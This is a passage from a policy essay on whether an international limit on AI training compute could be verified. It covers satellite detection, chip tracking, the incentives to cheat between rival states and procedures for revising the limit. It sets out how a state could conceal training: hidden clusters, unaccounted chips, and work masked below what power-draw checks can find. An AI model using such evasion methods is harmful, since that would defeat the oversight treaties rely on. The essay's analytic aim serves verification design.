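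Electricity records also become less useful as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts, and inspectors could conceivably visit them all. Between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 megawatts, and millions of other American businesses have loads of that size. A state can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts, while 100,000 H100s need about 130.

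The figure of 10,000 chips is based on one study, as Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge. In that study, a program for recognising data centres in satellite images identified all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. The largest of the four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study did not test any facilities between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. The detection limit could be nearer 3,000 chips than 10,000, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect even smaller facilities.

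Finding a data centre in a large country is also harder than recognising one in a picture. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold about 15% of the world's frontier AI chips, though it looked only for large facilities. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites will be too obscure to find, and that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a lot of computing.

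A state that wanted to hide chips would probably do it on land. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) found in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that satellites would struggle to detect the heat from 100,000 chips on the seabed. But large training runs need frequent repairs. Meta's training run for a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days. Technicians can't easily replace a cable under water, and the ships that lay power cables are few and easy to track. Teague and colleagues think a mine or an ordinary-looking industrial building would be a much easier hiding place.

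### From chips to FLOP

To compare these sizes with a training limit, assume that each chip runs at the H100's peak 16-bit speed of 989 trillion FLOP/s with 40% utilisation. The time a run takes is then

time = training compute / (number of chips × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s × 0.4)

| H100s | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 1 month |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 10 months |
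| 1,000 | 1 month | 8 years |
| 100 | 10 months | 80 years |
| 16 | 5 years | 500 years |

A hidden facility with slightly under 10,000 chips, just too small for satellites to find reliably, could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a year. A limit that relied on spotting buildings could not be much lower than that. If a state concealed 100,000 chips, it could perform 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year.

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a hundred times too low to enforce this way. A thousand chips could reach it in a month, in a building that looks like a hotel from above, and 80 chips could reach it in a year. Even a site large enough to be conspicuous could finish in three days, so inspectors would have to find it before it started running. They might find a large new site in time, because construction takes months or years and satellite images can show workers clearing the land. They would be less likely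 to find chips moved into an existing factory.

Satellites are better suited to checking the higher ceilings. Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison of proposals shows that Miotti and colleagues would also forbid any cluster faster than 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and Aguirre any faster than 10²⁰. At peak speed, those limits correspond to about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s. Both proposals also require licences for much smaller clusters, starting at about 100 H100s in one and 1,000 in the other, and regulators would need other ways to find those.

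### Sixteen chips for two years

MIRI calculates that 16 H100s, the most its draft treaty allows outside monitored facilities, would take 730 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The arithmetic is

10²⁴ / (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ s ≈ 730 days

The notes to the draft explain that MIRI's two-year figure assumes 8-bit arithmetic at 50% utilisation. An H100 performs 8-bit operations twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the result is the same as for 16-bit arithmetic at full speed, which real training runs don't achieve. The treaty would count every 8-bit operation in full, so the figure is correct under the treaty's rules. At 40% utilisation, the run would take about two and a half years with 8-bit arithmetic and five with 16-bit.

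MIRI thinks such a long run might be detected, but concedes that inspectors probably can't reliably monitor clusters of 16 chips. A bigger problem is that a state could use several such clusters at once. Five clusters of 16 would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a year, even with 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, if they lost no efficiency by exchanging data over the internet.

The draft forbids this kind of distributed training. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how the drafters also closed a loophole in the definition of a cluster by limiting its total memory as well as its speed. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. That would mean tens of thousands of sites, and some of the technicians who visited them would probably talk. This is a good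 argument for frontier-scale models, but the change gives little protection against a run slightly above 10²⁴ FLOP, which might need only a handful of sites and a few trusted technicians.

### Following chips from the factory

Inspectors can't find every small building, so MIRI's draft relies on tracking chips. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a declared data centre. Owners would have to give two weeks' notice before moving chips, and a broken chip would stay on the register until inspectors had certified its destruction.

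Tracking new chips is feasible because few companies can make the parts. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates about 90% of the most advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed to make them, and three companies produce the fast memory that AI chips use. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore think tracking would work even under a low limit, because inspectors would follow each chip individually. If tracking failed at a factory, governments could stop production there. China is developing its own supply chain, which would need the same inspections. However, a chip factory would be much harder to hide than a data centre.

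Watching factories has some precedent. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors could monitor the gates of designated missile plants and weigh the larger vehicles that left. AI chips are harder to monitor, as Scher and colleagues admit, because nobody can tell from the outside what a chip does, and chips are also far smaller than missiles.

The main difficulty is the chips that companies have already sold. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, but that about a million would remain unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. *The Closing Window* points out that smuggled chips may be missing from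 the sales and financial records that investigators would use. Governments that expect an agreement might also stockpile chips before it takes effect.

One owner is unlikely to hold all the missing chips, but a cheat would need very few of them. A thousand chips are enough for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, and they make up 0.1% of the missing million and 0.005% of the world total. Even if records accounted for 99.9% of all chips, 20,000 would remain untraced.

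AI chips usually last only a few years, so the hidden stock would gradually wear out if no more chips were hidden. That would help a little, but better training methods would make the surviving chips more useful. If training efficiency tripled each year, a hidden chip that survived for three years would be as useful for training as 27 such chips had been at the start.

Tracking also shows only where the chips are, not what they are computing, and a declared site could have hidden rooms. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit data centres during construction, as the IAEA does with nuclear plants. Inspectors could also measure a site's electricity use, but Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, tested Nvidia A100s and found that an operator could still hide work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. The strictest extra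 checks, including rerunning the declared work, reduced the hidden work they couldn't rule out to about 6%. If that share also applied to a site with 10,000 H100s, it would allow about 1.8 × 10²⁵ hidden FLOP a year, or 18 runs at MIRI's ceiling.

### Precaution against detectability

Precaution and better training methods are reasons to lower the limit, but inspectors need a high one because large runs take large buildings. According to Anthropic's chief architect, most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used less than 10²⁶ FLOP, so a limit of about 1.2 × 10²⁶, which might be enforceable by satellite, would have allowed them. A limit of 10²⁴ would have forbidden far more, but a state could break it with 80 untraced chips.

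The two bounds on a defensible limit, the largest run a state could hide and the smallest that might be dangerous, are also moving the wrong way. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that one of Google's data centres has about 840 H100-equivalents per megawatt and will have about 2,300 by late 2028, as newer chips replace or join the old ones. A 10-megawatt building with the same mix of chips would go from about 8,400 H100-equivalents to 23,000 without looking any different. Scher and Thiergart put the general improvement in computing per watt at about 1.6-fold a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency, this means that after two years a building with the same power supply could train a model that would need

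1.6² × 3² ≈ 23

times as much compute with today's methods.

An agreement could slow both trends. If inspectors tracked all new chips, a hidden site would have only old ones, and restrictions on research would slow the improvement in methods. Scher and colleagues consider research restrictions necessary partly for this reason. They say that without these restrictions, the smallest cluster that inspectors must monitor would have to shrink by a factor of three each year. At that rate, it would fall from 16 chips to one in about two and a half years.

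Negotiators faced a similar conflict over nuclear tests in 1963. They gave up on a complete ban and signed a treaty that left out underground tests. War on the Rocks notes that these were the ones that required intrusive verification. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground. If an AI agreement covered only runs that satellites could reveal, developers would have a strong incentive to get more out of smaller runs.

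Another option is to set the legal limit below what inspectors can reliably detect, as the IAEA's system does with small diversions of plutonium. An AI agreement could likewise ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but set inspectors the goal of finding any hidden group of 1,000 chips within a year. A group just below that size could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in that time, so a cheat might exceed the limit twelvefold without being caught. The parties could accept this if they believed a run of that size was still safe. They would then need a safety margin of more than twelvefold above the legal limit, and better training methods would shrink that margin every year.

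## Whether a number set by convention can hold between distrustful states

Whether rival states can verify compliance with a compute limit is a separate question from whether compliance makes either of them safer. A limit high enough for inspectors to enforce by satellite would still permit very capable models. A ban on dangerous models would protect both states if they obeyed it, but neither could prove that the other had. A limit can be verifiable without corresponding to anything in nature, and it needs to track danger only if it is also meant to make the states safer.

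### Why an arbitrary number can work

The economist Thomas Schelling asked students when and where they would meet a stranger in New York if they could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Each student expected others to think of it, though it isn't an especially good meeting place. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) applies this idea of a "focal point" to bargaining. Someone who retreats from a demand of 60% to 50% can plausibly stop there, while someone who retreats to 49% looks likely to keep retreating.

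Most drafters of AI agreements have chosen powers of ten, which are focal in this sense. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists an exception, a proposal by Bilge to prohibit training above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Powers of ten narrow the options, but states must still agree on which one to use. They also make concessions large, because the next obvious stopping place after 10²⁴ is 10²⁵, which is ten times higher.

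The philosopher David Lewis built on Schelling's work in a 1969 book. He defined a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007). Americans drive on the right because other Americans do, and driving on the left would work equally well if everyone did it. Lewis also required common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the rule, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on.

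A compute limit has to be clear enough for two experts with the same records to reach the same verdict. Each government must also know that the other counts in the same way, so the treaty should include the counting rules along with the number. The number must also be hard to change, or neither side could plan around it. None of these conditions requires a natural constant. Scher and colleagues add that numerical caps prevent disputes over how to interpret a phrase.

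The 1987 missile treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union supports this. It banned their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, although a missile doesn't become more dangerous at exactly 500. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance flown in a test, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel. When the United States later accused Russia of breaking the treaty with a new cruise missile, Russia answered that the missile's range was 480 kilometres. Both sides accepted the 500-kilometre limit but disagreed about the missile, much as in the dispute over 150-kiloton tests. The United States still withdrew in 2019, so agreeing on a number doesn't guarantee that a treaty will last.

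### Choosing a limit and keeping it

Lewis's theory better explains how states could settle on a number than why they would keep to it. A driver doesn't want to be the only one on the left, but a government might well prefer to train a larger model in secret while its rival obeys a compute limit. The governments' situation resembles the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating if the other cooperates, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat.

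The economist Robert Sugden argues that a convention can arise even here, if the players meet repeatedly and each cooperates as long as the other does. This requires each player to be able to see what the other did, which is the purpose of verification. It also requires a next round, because the threat to stop cooperating would do little to deter cheating if one secret training run could give a state a permanent advantage.

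MIRI thinks the temptation to cheat is an illusion, because everyone would lose a race to superintelligence. If both governments believed this, their situation would be closer to the stag hunt of game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them take part, and one who doubts the others goes after a hare instead. Each government would then want to comply as long as it trusted the other to do so, and inspectors would mainly have to reassure them. But negotiators can't count on both governments sharing MIRI's view, so it is safer to design the treaty for a state that would cheat if it saw an advantage in doing so.

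### An illustration of the gain from cheating

The following example uses invented values to show how better training methods change the incentive. Let G be the value to a state of being the only one with some forbidden ability, L what it loses if inspectors catch it in time, and p the chance that they do. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > (1 − p) × G

If getting caught costs three times as much as the ability is worth, a detection chance above 25% is enough to deter.

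Suppose that the ability takes 10²⁶ FLOP with the methods available when the parties sign, that the limit is 10²⁴, and that a cheat can hide 1,000 H100s. Over a year, those chips could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If training efficiency triples each year, the situation changes as follows:

| Years after signing | Compute needed for the ability | H100s needed for a one-year run | Who can get it |
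|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | nobody |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2,700 | nobody |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 900 | a cheat |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 300 | a cheat |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 100 | a cheat |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 30 | anyone, legally |

For almost two years G is zero, because the hidden chips can't complete the run. Cheating then becomes worthwhile, and the cluster that inspectors have to find shrinks from about 900 chips to about 100. Inspectors would have to keep their chance of finding it above 25% throughout. Towards the end the gain from cheating shrinks too, because a cheat gets only a head start. In the fifth year nobody needs to cheat, because a run below the limit is enough.

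With a tenfold yearly gain, cheating would become worthwhile after about 11 months and the ability would become legal after two years. If restrictions on research held the gain to 1.6-fold, these periods would lengthen to about four and a half years and almost ten. The example assumes that leaders know p and that a state caught in time gets nothing, and neither is certain.

If a limit stays fixed while methods improve, compliance could therefore reassure governments while the danger grows. Testing models from permitted runs would help. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lets its technical body test models that developers trained within the limits and use the results to judge whether the limits are too high. The tests could reveal a dangerous ability that a declared model already has, if the testers can bring it out. The parties would then have to agree to lower the limits.

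### Responding to a small breach

A government that catches its rival training a model with 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 4% over a limit of 10²⁴, has little reason to act. Sanctions would hurt its own economy too, and the extra compute makes the model hardly any more dangerous. Schelling raised a similar problem about limiting nuclear weapons in a war, in a passage that appears in Isegoria's *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries*: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" Schelling thought all-or-none distinctions have a simplicity that differences of degree lack, and any compute limit above zero rests on a difference of degree.

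Schelling wrote about restraint between enemies at war, who often have to guess each other's limits. Negotiators can write their limits down. The 150-kiloton limit, which also divided cases that differed only in degree, survived years of accusations that it had been broken. But with a written limit, a government still has to decide how to respond to the first small breach.

Schelling's Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005), gives a better reason to respond. It discusses why nobody had used nuclear weapons in war since 1945, and describes how John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state in the 1950s, wanted to get rid of the taboo against them. Schelling warned that an official like Dulles may try to dissolve a barrier on occasions when it matters little, so that it is no longer in the way when it matters a lot. The same could happen to a compute limit. Tolerating a run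 of 1.04 × 10²⁴ FLOP would do harm mostly by changing what the next developer expects to get away with.

Schelling also thought the taboo grew stronger with age. In 1964 President Johnson spoke of "19 peril-filled years" in which no nation had used the bomb against another, and Schelling thought those years were part of why breaking the record was such a serious decision. A new compute limit would have no such record, and a record would be hard to build if the number changed every two years.

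Exemptions pose a related risk. Schelling says the decisive argument against digging canals with nuclear explosions was that it would accustom the world to them. Exempting medical models from the ceiling could likewise make large training runs seem normal, though it would be a pity to give up useful medicine for this reason alone.

Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, an accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then order more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, or call for sanctions. But the council decides by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so each could apparently block a finding against itself. Each could also block a surprise inspection of a suspected site on its own territory.

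The accuser could still impose its own sanctions. The draft also permits "Protective Actions" as a last resort, up to military strikes on AI hardware, but no sensible government would bomb a data centre over an extra 4%. A small automatic penalty, such as shutting down the cluster for three months, would be more believable. Copying the breach, as Sugden's strategy suggests, would be a poor response. Answering one 160-kiloton test with another does little harm, but if a training run is dangerous, a second one adds to the danger.

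### Each side's preferred number

Two states may both want a limit but prefer different ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game in which two friends want to eat together but each prefers a different restaurant. Eating together is worth 2 to the friend who gets their favourite and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth nothing to either. If they toss one coin to decide, each gets 1.5 on average. If they can't coordinate and each chooses at random with the probabilities game theory recommends, each averages only about 0.67. Once both are at the same restaurant, neither gains by leaving alone, even if one would have preferred the other restaurant.

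In AI, a state with many chips has more to lose from a low limit, and a state with efficient methods can tolerate one more easily. Even after agreeing on 10²⁴, they could argue about the counting rules. The draft by Scher and colleagues counts 8-bit operations the same as higher-precision ones, so a developer whose chips are especially fast at 8-bit operations would reach the limit sooner. A state could accept a less favourable number in exchange for a better counting rule, or for something unrelated to AI. That might produce an agreement, but the number would then be an even poorer guide to where danger begins.

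The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows that states will sometimes accept numerical limits that require large sacrifices. It limited the size of warships and their guns, and Scher and colleagues note that it required naval powers to scrap dozens of their largest ships. It also allowed Japan only three tons of battleships for every five allowed to Britain or the United States, a ratio that many in the Japanese navy resented. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that Japan gave notice of termination after several parties had violated the treaty, either fully or in spirit.

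The limits lasted for more than a decade, which is encouraging, but the signatories had fought on the same side in the First World War. Setting the same ceiling for everyone would at least avoid an unequal ratio, though it would still affect the two sides differently.

### Ways to revise the number

The kiloton limit on nuclear tests never had to change, and the United States could change its supercomputer threshold on its own. A compute treaty would need a procedure for changing its threshold that neither side could easily exploit.

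| Method | How it would work | How a distrustful party could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number with a margin | the parties set the limit far below the suspected danger and leave it there | improve its methods in secret and refuse to talk once the margin is gone |
| Automatic formula | the limit falls on a schedule or with measured efficiency | hide its advances so that measured efficiency stays low |
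| Expert committee | specialists change the limit within agreed bounds | withhold data, block appointments or accuse the experts of bias |
| Consent of the parties | both governments approve each change | demand unrelated concessions in return for its vote |

A fixed number is the easiest to verify and the most likely to gain authority with age. But better methods could use up its safety margin within a few years.

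A formula with a fixed schedule needs no data that anyone could manipulate. If it assumed a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Three H100s could perform that many operations in a year, and inspectors would have no chance of finding them. If the formula used measured efficiency instead, it would rely on developers' secrets, and published estimates vary enough for each government to choose one that suits it. Finke describes a similar weakness in a rule that would relax a compute cap if AI caused no incidents. Someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

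The AI Act requires the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to amend the 10²⁵ threshold when developments such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware make this necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member governments objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time. This works because EU members have already accepted the Commission's authority and a common court. The United States and China share no comparable body, and either could use a right to object to block every change it disliked.

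California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update legal definitions that include the 10²⁶ threshold, but the legislature makes the decision. The department must consider, among other things, how easily outsiders can verify which developers the law covers. Rival states could accept a purely advisory committee more easily, since neither would give up control. But a government could ignore advice it disliked, or cite favorable advice to excuse a breach.

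MIRI's draft treaty relies on both a technical body and the consent of states. The technical body's director-general could change the compute thresholds immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it, and either power could veto it. A power that wanted to train a larger model could therefore wait a month and then use its veto. Amendments to the treaty itself also need the council's consensus, and the parties would hold a review conference every three years.

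Scher and colleagues say that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. It also lets one side stop the other from tightening them. Better methods weaken a fixed limit over time, so blocking a tightening has much the same effect as relaxing the limit. If methods improve threefold each year, then after the three years between review conferences, a run at the limit would be equivalent to one 27 times larger using the earlier methods.

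The parties could reverse the default, so that the limit fell on a schedule unless both agreed to keep it where it was. A party that blocked a decision would then face a stricter limit. This seems better than a veto on tightening, but it could also be abused. A state with better methods or hidden chips could insist on each reduction because a lower limit would hurt its rival more, and the rival might then leave the agreement.

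Finke recommends a default that favours a state that wants to leave. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the cap. If the parties couldn't agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end, so a state that wanted to leave would only have to keep disagreeing. Finke accepts this partly because governments are more likely to join an agreement they can leave. Finke ranks national sovereignty above verifiability for a similar reason.

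Finke would also let a state withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one. Scher and colleagues would require twelve months' notice, and the departing state would have to disable its large clusters or move them somewhere under the council's control. A great power that had decided to leave seems very unlikely to do that. MIRI itself gives the example of North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and continued its weapons programme despite sanctions.

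### The talks in late 2026

Diplomats have not yet begun arguing about numbers. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). *‘Under human control’* (The Business Times, 2026) reports that at the White House in September, Xi called for AI to stay "under human control" while Trump resisted curbs. They did agree to set up an AI safety channel and to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026).

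Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says they discussed superintelligence without giving a specific definition, and that the United States had tightened its restrictions on AI chip exports to China just before the meeting. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that they also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says neither government has explained how that will work.

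Public accounts of these talks mention no compute figure. Both governments can easily endorse "human control" because neither has said what would violate it. A number would make a violation much clearer, which may be why both would avoid one.

Britain wants the G20 countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: people should be able to control AI and step in when it goes wrong; developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should check how developers manage those risks; and AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of bad actors. None includes an amount of compute or a measured level of capability.

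The British government is seeking this agreement before it introduces its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead the effort but needs the United States and China to join.

Britain's AI Security Institute plans to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. A standard way to count training compute would be a useful part of them. Governments could adopt it without accepting a limit, and inspectors could test it on real clusters before anyone had a reason to accuse a rival of cheating.
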